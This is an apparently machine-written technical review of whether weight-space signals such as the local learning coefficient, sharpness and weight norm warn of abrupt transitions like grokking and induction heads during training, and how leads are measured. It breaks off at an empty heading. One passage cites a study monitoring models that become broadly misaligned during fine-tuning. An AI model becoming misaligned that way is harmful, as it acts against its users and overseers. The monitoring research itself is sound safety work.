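# Do Weight-Space Geometry Signals Anticipate Transitions in Neural Network Training?

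## The signals, the transitions and the test cases

A neural network in training sometimes makes no visible progress for thousands of steps and then improves abruptly. Researchers study weight-space geometry to find out whether any quantity computed from the network's weights changes before the improvement. Developers test their models at intervals, and a signal that reliably changed before a new ability appeared would give them early warning to test more thoroughly.

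The weights are the network's adjustable numbers, from eighteen in one toy model to billions in a large language model. The loss is a single score for how badly the outputs fit the training data. For a language model, it is the average surprise, in nats, at the token (a word or piece of a word) that came next. At each step, gradient descent takes a small random batch of data, works out which small change to the weights would lower the loss on that batch fastest, and makes that change. Researchers save copies of the weights during training, called checkpoints, and usually measure them after the run has finished. They often plot the loss alongside a probe accuracy, which is the share of correct answers on a fixed test of one skill.

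On such a plot, the loss may lie flat for a long stretch and then drop. That drop, or a matching jump in a probe, is a transition. Gradient descent keeps moving the weights throughout the flat stretch, so the weights trivially change before any transition. The harder question is whether a summary of the weights, computable from a checkpoint, signals the transition in time and gives no such signal in runs where no transition follows. Four candidates recur in the literature: the local learning coefficient, sharpness, the weight norm and turns in the output trajectory. Studies of grokking add the commutator defect, a probe of curvature that takes little compute.

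### The local learning coefficient

The local learning coefficient, or LLC, has the most theory behind it. It comes from singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics that the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed for models, such as neural networks, in which many different parameter settings produce the same behaviour. Watanabe's coefficient describes a whole model, and *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) adapted it to describe a single point in weight space.

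The definition is about volume. Take weights w₀ at a local minimum of the loss, a point from which no small move lowers it. Allow the loss to rise by less than ε, collect all the nearby weight settings that stay within that allowance, and call their volume V(ε). As ε shrinks the volume shrinks too, as a power of ε:

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ

The exponent λ is the LLC. (At some kinds of minimum, the formula has an extra factor, a power of −log ε.) Halving the allowance halves the volume when λ = 1, but leaves about 84% of it when λ = ¼. Lau and colleagues also interpret λ as the number of extra bits needed to halve an already small error.

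The LLC can be calculated directly for simple losses. If the loss along one direction is w², every weight within √ε of the minimum qualifies, so the direction contributes a length proportional to ε^½. With d such directions the lengths multiply to ε^(d/2), so the LLC is d/2, which is half the parameter count and the largest value possible. A direction that the network does not use contributes the same length whatever ε is, so it adds 0. A quartic direction, where the loss is w⁴, affects the loss but is very flat near the minimum. Its length is proportional to ε^¼, so it adds ¼. *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example w₁² + w₂⁴ + w₃⁴, whose LLC is ½ + ¼ + ¼ = 1. Contributions add up like this only when the loss is a sum over separate directions. The LLC of the product w₁²·w₂⁴ is ¼, because the low-loss points form a cross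 along the two axes and the thicker arm dominates the volume.

A low LLC therefore means a degenerate point, where the weights can change in many ways with almost no increase in loss. Researchers also call such points simple, which can mislead. Lau and colleagues construct a one-parameter model that blends the identity function with a random lookup table, designed so that the lookup table has the lower LLC, 1/16 against ½ for the identity function. The LLC measures how precisely a particular model's weights must be set to implement a solution, so even a complicated solution can have a low LLC.

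The LLC is attractive as an early-warning signal because it can differ between networks with the same loss. Lau and colleagues trained ResNet18, an image classifier, under a range of learning rates, batch sizes and momentum settings. Training loss reached zero in most cases, but the LLC estimates still differed, and they were lower where test accuracy was higher. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction to the field for mathematicians, describes the estimated coefficient as jumping at discrete moments in training, when new internal structure forms. A jump would be useful as a warning only if it came before the transition, not at the same time.

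### Estimating the LLC from a checkpoint

Nobody can measure a volume in millions of dimensions directly. Lau and colleagues instead disturb the weights and record how much the loss rises:

λ̂ = nβ · (average loss over weights sampled near w₀ − loss at w₀)

Here n is the number of training examples and β, the inverse temperature, is 1/log n. The sampling favours low loss and closeness to w₀. The probability of drawing w is proportional to exp(−nβL(w) − (γ/2)·|w − w₀|²), where γ sets how tightly the samples cluster around the starting point w₀.

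The formal justification uses the free energy formula, an expansion in which λ multiplies log n, but a short calculation shows why the recipe returns the right exponents. If we ignore γ and the loss along one direction is w², then the average of nβw² under a probability density proportional to exp(−nβw²) is exactly ½. For a quartic direction, with density proportional to exp(−nβw⁴), the average of nβw⁴ is exactly ¼. Along an unused direction the loss does not rise, so it contributes zero.

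Lau and colleagues draw the samples with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). Each step follows the loss gradient on a small batch, adds a pull back towards w₀ and adds random noise. Hoogland and colleagues ran 20 independent chains of 200 steps at each checkpoint of a two-layer language model with about 3 million parameters, which took around 200 hours in total on one A100 GPU. They also departed from the textbook β, replacing n/log n with m/log m, where m = 100 was the batch size, because the method needs tiny steps when n is large. The multiplier is then about 21.7, so an average loss rise of one nat gives an LLC of 21.7. *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (2025) defends other temperatures with a theorem of Watanabe's, which holds when β is any fixed multiple of 1/log n.

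The best evidence that LLC estimates are accurate comes from deep linear networks, which are stacks of weight matrices with nothing nonlinear in between, because a formula gives their true coefficient. Lau and colleagues built several hundred of these networks at random, with about a thousand to 100 million parameters. The estimates followed the true values closely, both at weights constructed to be exact minima and at weights found by ordinary training. However, they had to tune the sampler separately for each range of sizes, and ordinary networks have no known true value to tune against. In *Dead-Direction Signatures*, Shirodkar and Narayanan (2026) found that the calibrated LLC recovered 99% of the true value on average on a small regression problem with a known answer. But on transformers trained to do modular addition, it failed to rank the networks by width, even with nine times as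 much sampling. Shirodkar and Narayanan are proposing a rival measure that takes less compute, and the true ranking of those transformers is unknown, so the result is more a caution than a refutation. They report that an LLC estimate usually takes 10,000 to a million forward and backward passes per checkpoint.

The LLC estimate also depends on the sampler settings. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) changed only the sampler settings for one trained model and found that the final estimate varied log-linearly with γ. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) describes the accepted practice as choosing γ so that the samples cover the whole basin around the minimum without spilling into neighbouring ones. Lau and colleagues recommend values of 1 to 10 based on their work on linear networks, while Hoogland and colleagues used 100 or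 more for language models. Absolute LLC values from different papers are therefore not comparable. Changes between checkpoints under fixed settings are informative, but Hoogland and colleagues found that settings that behave well at the end of training can produce divergent estimates earlier on.

Estimates also differ in which loss they subtract. *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* (2026) compares three options on small image classifiers: the checkpoint's own loss, the lowest loss met during sampling, and a fixed loss from the end of training. With the fixed loss, the signal includes the training loss itself, so a drop in training loss moves the curve by construction. This matters to anyone checking whether the signal changes before a transition.

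The procedure can fail badly on a very large model. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) calculated that, by the end of one of its own SGLD chains, noise alone would have moved each weight by about 2.6 times the size of a typical weight. At the final checkpoint, the loss was 1.379 nats with unperturbed weights and averaged 10.562 over the samples. Removing the loss-gradient term from the sampler raised the average only to 11.594, so most of the rise came from noise that had wrecked the network, and very little from exploring nearby low-loss weights.

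### Networks that are not at a minimum

The LLC is defined at a local minimum, but an early-warning signal has to work in the middle of training, when a network is usually not at one. Hoogland and colleagues call it "a priori quite surprising" that the estimator works far from any minimum, since one would expect the sampler to move to lower loss. In their experience, the estimates are stable throughout training if γ is large enough. They speculate that the sampler may be estimating the LLC of a different function, one for which the current weights are a critical point, but they leave the question open. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) is more critical. It describes the localising term as ad hoc and proposes a volume measure that does without it.

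When the sampler does move to lower loss, the LLC estimate can be negative, although a true LLC never is. *Statistical Learning Analysis of Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026) treats a negative value as proof that the chain spent much of its time at lower loss than the starting point, which therefore was not a minimum. In *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) got negative estimates at some of the flattest points for a network with eighteen weights. They had used one set of sampler settings throughout because they could not know beforehand which plateau a training run would visit. The ordering of the estimates still agreed with theory, with lower values at more degenerate points. To get cleaner values, they retuned the step size for each group of points and discarded any chain in which more than 5% of the samples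 had a lower loss than the starting point.

Their diagnostic plots show a chain dropping from one plateau to the next one down. By the definition this is an error, but it also means the sampler could reach a lower-loss region while the loss curve was still flat, which has some bearing on what training might do next. An odd reading just before a transition could therefore be an artefact of this sort and still be an early sign of the transition.

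### Sharpness

Sharpness, the older and more familiar measure, is the curvature of the loss at the current weights. The usual summaries are the largest eigenvalue and the trace of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to every pair of weights. The largest eigenvalue is the curvature in the most steeply curving direction, and the trace is the total over all directions. Sharpness can be measured without a tuned sampler and makes sense away from a minimum.

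Its weakness is that it uses only second derivatives. The table gives four possible losses along a single direction, each with its minimum at w = 0.

| Loss along the direction | Second derivative at the minimum | Contribution to the LLC |
|---|---|---|
| w² | 2 | ½ |
| 100w² | 200 | ½ |
| w⁴ | 0 | ¼ |
| 0 (unused) | 0 | 0 |

The second derivative of w⁴ is 12w², which is zero at the minimum, so no quantity computed from the Hessian there can distinguish a quartic direction from one that has no effect on the loss. The LLC can distinguish them, but it is the same for w² and 100w². A transition that steepened the basin without changing its shape would therefore raise sharpness but leave the true LLC unchanged.

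Sharpness also depends on how the network is parameterized. In a network with ReLU units (which pass positive inputs through and set negative ones to zero), doubling the weights going into a layer and halving those coming out changes the Hessian but not the function the network computes. Lau and colleagues prove that the LLC stays the same under any smooth, invertible change of variables.

In practice, the two measures differ less than these contrasts suggest. Lau and colleagues point out that if Gaussian noise of variance σ² replaces the sampling around w₀, the average rise in loss is roughly σ²/2 times the Hessian trace. When γ is so large that the pull back to w₀ swamps the loss gradient, the LLC estimate is therefore close to a rescaled trace. Users raise γ to keep the estimates stable away from minima, so some published LLC curves may reflect sharpness more than their label implies.

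Hoogland and colleagues plotted the local learning coefficient (LLC) and Hessian statistics for a small transformer trained on linear regression. The two measures sometimes rose together and sometimes moved in opposite directions, and the Hessian statistics revealed only one of the four stage boundaries identified from plateaus in the LLC. The researchers attribute this to the largest eigenvalues, which dominate the statistics and obscure finer changes. The comparison takes the LLC's boundaries as the standard, so it cannot by itself show which measure tracks the network's development better.

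### The weight norm

The weight norm is the length of the weight vector:

|w| = √(w₁² + w₂² + … + w_d²)

The weight norm takes very little compute, needs no data and has no settings. It does not measure the loss, and two networks with the same norm can behave in entirely different ways. Many training recipes deliberately reduce the norm through weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at every step, so its changes partly reflect the recipe.

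Anyone proposing a signal that takes more compute than the weight norm should show that it adds something to the norm. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) compares the norm with LLC estimates on 25 independently seeded agents in a toy reinforcement-learning task. The weight norm rose steadily during training, with no obvious point at which to signal a transition, while the LLC estimates rose in steps, typically falling a little within each step. This result comes from one task and one training recipe, and the norm could behave differently where weight decay is strong.

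### The output trajectory

The output trajectory tracks changes in the network's outputs during training, rather than in its weights. Hoogland and colleagues run every checkpoint on the same fixed set of inputs and join each checkpoint's outputs into one long vector. They then use principal component analysis to find the few directions along which these vectors vary most. Projecting the vectors onto the leading components and smoothing the result gives a curve over training time that can be plotted. The top three components held 56%, 15% and 7% of the variance in their language model, and 65%, 8% and 5% in their regression transformer.

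Hoogland and colleagues look for two kinds of trajectory turn. The first is a cusp, where the curve's velocity and acceleration both fall to zero and it may set off again in a sharply different direction. The second is a spot of tight circling, which they find using osculating circles. The osculating circle at a point is the circle that best fits the curve there, so it is large where the curve is nearly straight and small where it bends sharply. The circle's centre shifts as the point moves along the curve. Where the centres bunch together, the curve behaves for a while as if it were orbiting a fixed point. When a turn occurs at the same moment in every pairing of the leading components, Hoogland and colleagues call the point in output space that the turns share a "form".

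Hoogland and colleagues insist on this coincidence because the principal components of a pure random walk also trace smooth, regular oscillations, so a single bend doesn't establish a transition. They plot Brownian motion beside their own data and find that many of their components resemble it only in certain stages of training. The method is also limited as an early warning, because the components are computed from all the checkpoints, including those after the turn, and the smoothing uses later points too. Using it during training would require recomputing the curve as it grew, and the turn might then look different or appear later.

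Strictly, this signal is measured in output space, not weight space. Two networks with different weights but identical outputs sit at the same point of the trajectory, so weight changes that leave the outputs unchanged do not register. Researchers study it together with the weight-space signals because Hoogland and colleagues introduced it as a companion to the LLC, using plateaus in the LLC to locate stage boundaries and turns in the trajectory to corroborate them. The question of timing is also the same for both.

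### The test cases

Most of the evidence comes from three kinds of transition that researchers can reproduce cheaply.

Grokking is a jump in test accuracy long after the network has fitted its training data. Alethea Power and colleagues described it in 2022 on small algorithmic tasks. A standard example is modular addition, in which the network adds two numbers and gives the remainder after division by a fixed number. Shirodkar and Narayanan trained 120 transformers on this task, and 101 grokked. A signal can give a false alarm in runs that fail to grok, like the other 19.

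An induction head is a type of attention head, a component of transformers, the network design behind current language models. At each position, an attention head copies information from some of the earlier tokens. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts whatever followed it. If a text has mentioned "Marisol Quispe" once, for example, the head predicts "Quispe" after the next "Marisol". It depends on a previous-token head in an earlier layer, which attends to the token just before each position. In 2022, Catherine Olsson and colleagues linked the sudden appearance of induction heads during training to in-context learning, a model's ability to predict better as it reads more of a text. Hoogland and colleagues score that ability as the loss at the 500th token minus the loss at the 50th.

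The toy model of superposition, which Nelson Elhage and colleagues introduced in 2022, is a tiny network that compresses several features into fewer dimensions and then reconstructs them. Chen and colleagues study the case of six features and two dimensions. Each feature is represented by an arrow in the plane, and the arrows settle into regular polygons. During training, the loss stays nearly flat near one arrangement, then drops suddenly as the arrows move to another. For some of the polygons, they can calculate the LLC exactly. The hexagon uses all eighteen parameters, but rotating the whole figure doesn't change the loss, so seventeen directions affect it and the LLC is half that number, 8.5. The pentagon leaves out one feature, which frees three more parameters and gives an LLC of 7.

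## How a lead or a lag is measured

A transition usually takes hundreds or thousands of training steps, and so does the change in any signal that might come before it. To measure which came first, a researcher has to choose one step to represent each.

Golwala (2026), in *ILDR*, trained small transformers on modular multiplication and tracked a ratio computed from the network's second-to-last layer: how far apart examples with different answers lie, relative to the spread among examples with the same answer. In one run the ratio crossed its threshold at step 4,000, and accuracy on held-out examples passed 95% at step 5,000. Step 4,000 is the alarm, the step at which the signal crosses its threshold. Step 5,000 is the event, the step at which the transition counts as having happened. The lead is the difference:

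lead = event step − alarm step

In this run, the lead is 1,000 steps. A negative lead is called a lag. The lead fraction, which is the lead divided by the event step, is 20%. An alarm in a run with no transition is a false alarm, and the false-alarm rate is the share of such runs with at least one false alarm.

### A curve that leads itself

Suppose a network's test accuracy follows a logistic curve, the standard S-shape, with its centre at step 10,000 and a width of 500 steps:

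p(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(t − 10,000)/500))

Accuracy then reaches a share q at step 10,000 + 500 · ln(q/(1 − q)). For q = 10% the logarithm is −2.20, which gives step 8,901. For q = 98% it is 3.89, which gives step 11,946. If a researcher takes the 10% crossing as the alarm and the 98% crossing as the event, the measured lead is 3,045 steps, a quarter of the run, even though both crossings are on the same curve. Swapping the two thresholds produces a lag of the same size. A lead in steps therefore can't be interpreted unless the researcher states both criteria.

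Researchers studying grokking choose different criteria. Xu's *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* (2026) uses the commutator defect as the signal on modular arithmetic. Xu's *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) extends the method to two language-like tasks, SCAN and Dyck. *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* (Wang, Ying and Kanamori, 2026) fits a linear model to recent changes in the network's confidence on 100 fixed examples and uses the model's error as the signal. The last column of the table shows where the logistic curve above would meet each event criterion.

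| Study | Event (test accuracy) | Alarm | Event step on the logistic curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu, modular arithmetic | first reaches 90% | defect above 10 times its early baseline, and above 20 | 11,100 |
| Golwala | first exceeds 95% | ratio above 2.5 times its value at step 3,000 | 11,470 |
| Xu, SCAN and Dyck | 98% at three evaluations in a row | same as for modular arithmetic | 11,950 |
| Wang and colleagues | first reaches 99% | error above 10 times the run's baseline in two consecutive windows | 12,300 |

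Changing only the event criterion moves the event by about 1,200 steps, more than the mean lead of 1,117 steps that Xu reports on modular arithmetic. This shift is proportional to the width of the curve, so on a steeper curve with a width of 100 it would be 240 steps.

Alarms set at a multiple of a baseline can go off very early. If the logistic curve rises from a baseline of 0.1% instead of zero, it reaches ten times that baseline at about step 7,650, which is 4,300 steps before it reaches 98%.

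Lags depend on the criteria too. Golwala also tested the weight norm, placing the alarm where the norm fell below 75% of its value at step 3,000. The alarm came after the event in all eight seeds, by 450 steps on average, and Golwala concludes that the norm's fall is a consequence of grokking, not a precursor. But a 90% threshold would have placed the alarm at the same step or earlier, possibly before the event.

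The most extreme example is one of Xu's runs on Dyck, a task in which the network reads a string of brackets and tracks how deeply they are nested. At the highest learning rate, accuracy crossed 98% more than 80 times. It first reached 98% at step 900, the same step as the alarm, but did not hold it for three evaluations until step 11,900. The lead is therefore 11,000 steps under Xu's criterion and zero under a first-crossing criterion. Xu has good reason to require a sustained result, since a network that reaches 98% and loses it has not settled, but someone monitoring for a dangerous ability would probably care about its first appearance.

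### Lead as a fraction of the run

At a lower learning rate, each step changes the weights less, so the same development takes more steps. Researchers use the lead fraction to compare runs at different speeds, but it can make an uninformative alarm look impressive. An alarm that always goes off at step 1,000, whatever the network is doing, has a lead fraction of 41% if the event comes at step 1,700 and 99% if it comes at step 115,000.

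Those are the earliest and latest event steps among the runs that raised an alarm in Xu's experiments on SCAN, where the network turns commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. The alarms all came between steps 700 and 3,000, and the lead fractions ranged from 44% to 97%. Xu finds that the lead grows as a power of the event step, with an exponent of 1.18 on SCAN and 1.27 on modular arithmetic. Because the exponent is above 1, Xu concludes that the warning window widens faster than training slows down. But an alarm that always came at the same step c would also give an exponent above 1, because the lead for an event at step t would be t − c and the slope on a log-log plot would be t/(t − c). The exponent therefore does not show that the alarm responds to the coming event.

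The fraction is also unknown until the event happens. A developer who sees an alarm at step 3,000 cannot tell from it whether the event is 1,000 or 100,000 steps away.

### Look-ahead

Look-ahead is the use of later data to compute a signal's value at an earlier step. This is an easy mistake when analysing a finished run, and it can create a false lead. For example, if a signal is flat until step 10,000 and then jumps, smoothing it by averaging over the 1,000 steps on either side of each point makes the curve start to rise at step 9,000.

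Identifying a plateau requires later data even without smoothing, because a curve that has flattened may stay flat, turn down or resume its climb. Hoogland and colleagues fit a Gaussian process (a flexible smooth curve) to the LLC over the whole run and mark stage boundaries where the slope of the fitted curve is zero. They report that the boundaries depend on the checkpoint spacing, the amount of smoothing and the tolerance for calling a slope zero. These boundaries may date a change well, but nobody could have drawn them at the time.

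The principal components of the output trajectory also depend on data from later in training. For the weights, Xu avoids this by computing the components from only the snapshots saved up to each step. In one Dyck run, the share of variance on the first component peaked at step 600 and the event came at step 2,900, which Xu counts as a lead of 2,300 steps. But a peak is recognisable only once a later value is lower, and Xu saved snapshots every 200 steps, so nobody could have spotted this one before step 800.

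Statisticians distinguish offline from online change-point detection. *Online change point detection under heavy-tailedness and contamination* (2026) describes offline analysis as retrospective work on a fixed dataset, and online detection as aiming to declare a change as soon as possible while controlling false alarms. *State-of-the-Art in Sequential Change-Point Detection* (2011) explains that trying too hard to avoid false alarms causes a long delay between the change and its detection. This delay shortens the usable lead. If a signal starts to move 1,000 steps before the event and the detector takes 400 steps to detect the change, the usable lead is 600 steps.

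An online rule can also make a lead impossible. Golwala's alarm compares each reading with the one at step 3,000 and checks every 100 steps, so it cannot go off before step 3,100. When Golwala trained on 40% and 50% of the data instead of the usual 30%, the networks grokked at steps 3,000 and 3,100, and the leads were −500 and 0. No signal could have had a positive lead in these runs under this rule, though Golwala may be right that with more data the internal reorganisation and the improvement happen almost together.

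### Ranking runs and giving warning

A signal can correctly order runs by when they transition and still give almost no warning. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, trained 30 small transformers that differed only in their random seeds and compared two rules for predicting when each would develop induction. One rule was based on the previous-token head and the other on the training loss. Both ordered the runs almost perfectly, with a rank correlation of 0.977, where 1 is exact agreement. But the median lead was 975 steps for the previous-token rule and 50 for the loss rule, which got the order right by detecting each transition as it began.

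Predicting whether a run will have a transition at all is another kind of ranking. Wang and colleagues tested their signal on five runs that grokked and twelve that did not. It scored 0.93 on AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen grokking run scores higher than a randomly chosen non-grokking one. With 60 such pairs, that means about 56 were in the right order. To raise an alarm, though, they had to fix a threshold, and the results were much less impressive:

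| Alarm rule | Grokking runs caught, of 5 | False alarms, of 12 | Median lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| above 5 times baseline once | 5 | 11 | 1,774 steps |
| above 10 times baseline in two consecutive windows | 4 | 6 | 1,068 steps |
| above 20 times baseline once | 2 | 3 | not given |

The loosest rule has the longest lead because it raises an alarm in almost every run. The median of 1,068 steps counts only successful alarms, and its 95% interval runs from 142 to 2,426. In a smaller comparison, all four grokking runs raised an alarm, but only two did so before the event. Leaving late alarms out of the median makes the signal look better than it is. On another set of seeds, the rule caught none of the grokking runs.

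Some monitors detect a change without giving advance warning. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) covers models that become broadly misaligned during fine-tuning. The alarm is the first step at which predicted misalignment crosses 6%, and the event is the first step at which measured misalignment does. In the 24 runs with both an alarm and an event, 4 alarms came before the event, 16 at the same checkpoint and 4 after, for a median lead of zero. Such a monitor could still replace a resource-intensive test.

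### Runs in which nothing happens

In the middle row of Wang and colleagues' table, ten runs raised an alarm and four of them grokked. If runs with and without a transition raised alarms at the same rates as here, but only one run in twenty had a transition, about 8% of alarms would be correct. Calculating this figure requires data from runs without a transition as well as successful ones.

Ecologists met this problem earlier, when they studied warning signs for the collapse of lakes and fisheries. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, simulated populations that were not drifting towards a tipping point and could collapse only by chance. They selected 266 runs that collapsed and examined the period just before. Variance and autocorrelation, two popular warning signs, tended to rise more in these runs than in a random sample of the simulations.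 A researcher who looked only at collapses would have wrongly concluded that the signs had detected a drift towards a tipping point. Boettiger and Hastings note that replicated experiments avoid the problem, and researchers can retrain a small network from new seeds with little compute. Jäger and Füllsack (2019), in *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis*, identify classes of systems that always show warning signals but never have a critical transition.

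The commutator defect has the same difficulty in neural networks. Xu included two arithmetic operations that the network never learned to generalise. Their defect still grew to between 30 and 50 times its baseline, well past the tenfold increase that is one condition of the alarm rule. Operations that grokked reached at least 513 times baseline, so the two groups are easy to tell apart at the end of training. Xu acknowledges, however, that their early curves overlap.

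It can be hard to tell whether a run is truly negative, meaning that the transition would never happen. Wang and colleagues stopped training at 6,000 steps, and a run that had not grokked by then might have done so later, so an alarm in that run could be early rather than false. The clearest negatives are runs designed so that the ability cannot form, for instance because it would not help the network fit the training data.

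### What to ask of a claimed lead

Five questions help in judging any report that a signal came before a transition:

- **Was the signal available at the time?** An online signal uses only checkpoints up to the alarm, with a threshold fixed beforehand. A boundary drawn on a finished curve is evidence about the order of events, but not about warning.
- **What counted as the event?** A lead that changes sign under another reasonable criterion is weak evidence. The criterion should also be absolute. Howe dropped events defined as a share of a run's own maximum, because one late outlier can move them.
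- **How many independent runs were there?** Repetition guards against luck but not against a lenient criterion. Xu found a lead in 12 runs out of 12, which would have a probability of 1 in 4,096 if the order were a coin flip. The logistic curve would also lead itself 12 times out of 12.
- **Were there runs without a transition, and how many raised an alarm?**
- **Would the loss or accuracy curve have given the same warning?** In Golwala's early-stopping test, accuracy 200 steps after the alarm was already between 32% and 99% in four of five runs, when guessing would score about 1%. An alarm set at 10% accuracy would have gone off no more than 200 steps later in those four runs.

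## What theory says about the order of events

For a simple enough learner, researchers can solve equations for both the signal and the transition to see which comes first. There are three main accounts of abrupt change. In the first, two regions of weight space compete and the favored one changes, which implies that the signal doesn't move before the transition. In the second, training slides off a saddle, a point where the loss is flat but falls away in some directions. This usually implies that the signal moves shortly before the transition. In the third, the random noise of training pushes the network over a barrier, so a signal could warn that a transition is possible but not predict when it will happen.

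### Competition between regions of weights

Singular learning theory describes a Bayesian learner, which does not settle on one set of weights. It keeps a probability distribution over all possible weights, called the posterior, and updates it with each new example. After n examples, a region's share of the posterior is proportional to exp(−F), where F is the region's free energy:

F ≈ n·L + λ·log n + c

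L is the lowest loss in the region, λ is the LLC at the point where the loss is lowest, and c is roughly constant. The region with the lowest free energy contains most of the posterior probability.

The λ·log n term comes from the volume definition of the LLC. After n examples, weights whose loss is within about 1/n of the best still fit almost equally well. Their volume is proportional to (1/n)^λ, and minus the logarithm of that is λ·log n. A region with a high LLC is therefore at a disadvantage, but the disadvantage grows only logarithmically, while the benefit of a lower loss grows in proportion to n. With enough examples, the posterior moves from a simple region A to a more complex region B that fits better. The switch comes at the critical sample size, where the two free energies are equal:

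n·(L_A − L_B) = (λ_B − λ_A)·log n + (c_B − c_A)

Chen and colleagues applied this equation to the pentagon and hexagon solutions of the toy model of superposition. The hexagon's loss is lower by 0.02055, its LLC is higher by 1.5 and its constant is higher by about 2.75, which gives a critical sample size of 601. They then sampled the posterior directly, using ten datasets at each sample size, and found that the hexagon replaced the pentagon as the dominant solution between 600 and 700 examples.

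Under this formula, neither the loss nor the LLC can change before the other. If region B holds a share p of the posterior, the average loss is (1 − p)·L_A + p·L_B, and the average LLC is (1 − p)·λ_A + p·λ_B. Both depend on n only through p, so as the loss falls and the LLC rises, they have always completed the same fraction of their change. This holds throughout the switch, which is gradual. If only these two regions mattered, the hexagon's share would rise from 10% to 90% between about 480 and 720 examples.

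This result is about a Bayesian learner seeing more data, whereas a network in training usually takes more steps on a fixed dataset. Chen and colleagues say that the two kinds of transition need not be related. For example, they never saw the pentagon turn into the hexagon during training, although the posterior makes that switch. They propose a weaker link, the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis: whenever training jumps from one solution to another, the posterior switches between the same two solutions at some sample size. If the constants are equal, a switch to a lower loss requires a higher LLC, so the hypothesis predicts the direction in which the LLC moves during training, but not the step at which it moves.

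In grokking, the memorising and generalising solutions both fit the training data almost perfectly, so the n·L terms nearly cancel and the posterior prefers the solution with the lower LLC. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, by Cullen and colleagues, describes grokking as a move from a memorising region with a high LLC to a generalising region with a low one. The LLC should therefore fall across the transition, the opposite of what Chen and colleagues describe, so anyone monitoring it would need to know beforehand which kind of transition to expect. The dataset is also fixed, so the posterior prefers the generalising region throughout training, and this preference cannot explain when the network moves there. Cullen and colleagues accept this, using the LLC to rank the solutions and attributing the timing to the dynamics of training.

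The formulas that Cullen and colleagues derive also do not establish that the memorising solution has the higher LLC. For modular addition with modulus p, in a two-layer network with K hidden units that square their inputs, they derive an LLC between ½p(2p − 1) and ½pK for the memorising solution and ½K(3p − 1) for the generalising one. With p = 53 and K = 1,024, as in their main experiment, the memorising LLC is between about 2,800 and 27,100, and the generalising LLC is higher, at about 80,900. The generalising formula assumes that every hidden unit contributes something distinct, and Cullen and colleagues note that the value would be lower if the network effectively used fewer units. But the network would have to use no more than 343 of its 1,024 units for the generalising LLC to fall below even the top of the memorising range. The comparison is also uneven, because the memorising formula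 treats the first layer as frozen. The evidence that the LLC falls during grokking is therefore empirical.

### Escape from a saddle

The clearest account of how long a plateau lasts comes from linear networks. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, split the training data into independent modes, each linking one pattern in the inputs to one pattern in the outputs. A mode's strength in the data is s. In a network with two layers of weights, each mode has one effective weight per layer. If both equal w, the network's strength for that mode is a = w², and the loss from the mode is ½(s − a)². With a small learning rate, gradient descent follows

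τ·dw/dt = w(s − a)

where τ is one over the learning rate. Since a = w², the rate of change of a is 2w·dw/dt, so

da/dt = 2a(s − a)/τ

The point a = 0 is the saddle. A network that starts exactly there never moves. One that starts nearby grows exponentially, but from so little that the loss looks flat. Solving the equation gives the time to go from strength a₁ to strength a₂:

t = (τ/2s) · ln[a₂(s − a₁) / (a₁(s − a₂))]

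The mode takes (τ/2s)·ln 81, or about 2.2τ/s, to rise from 10% to 90% of full strength. The weight's final size is √s, so the weight reaches 10% of its final size when the mode is at only 1% of full strength. The mode then takes another (τ/2s)·ln 11, or about 1.2τ/s, to reach 10%. The weight therefore leads the mode by a little more than half the length of the transition.

A longer plateau does not lengthen this lead, because the starting strength does not enter into it:

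| Starting strength, as a share of s | Time until the mode reaches 10% | Lead of the weight | Lead fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 3.5τ/s | 1.2τ/s | 34% |
| 10⁻⁶ | 5.8τ/s | 1.2τ/s | 21% |
| 10⁻¹² | 12.7τ/s | 1.2τ/s | 9% |

Much of the lead comes from the choice of scale. When the weight reaches 10% of its final size, the loss has already fallen by 2%, so someone who could detect that fall would get the same warning from the loss curve at the same step. The weight is easier to read only because it is the square root of the strength, and the square root of a small number is much larger than the number. *Escape dynamics and implicit bias of one-pass SGD in overparameterized quadratic networks* (2026) derives a similar pattern for networks that square their inputs, where the loss also contains a tiny term that grows exponentially from the beginning of the plateau.

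Curvature does no better. For this mode, the Hessian has two eigenvalues, 3a − s and s − a. The trace is their sum, 2a, so it rises exactly in step with the mode. The largest eigenvalue starts at s, dips to s/2 when the mode is half learned and ends at 2s. The negative eigenvalue, 3a − s, is more useful. It stays close to −s for the whole plateau, which shows that the loss can fall in that direction and how fast the network will eventually move along it. Because it barely changes, it isn't enough to predict when the plateau will end. But anyone who also knew a, the distance already travelled in that direction, could calculate this from the formula. The LLC is not defined here, because a saddle is not a minimum.

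Saxe and colleagues found that their formula closely matched simulations of linear networks started from small random weights, and of a nonlinear tanh network, on a task with 32 input patterns. They warn that the nonlinear agreement probably depends on the task. It is much harder to prove that realistic networks move from one saddle to the next. According to *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025), researchers had proved this for linear networks and for two-layer nonlinear networks on particular training data, but not over a whole training run in deeper nonlinear networks.

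### A longer lead from silent alignment

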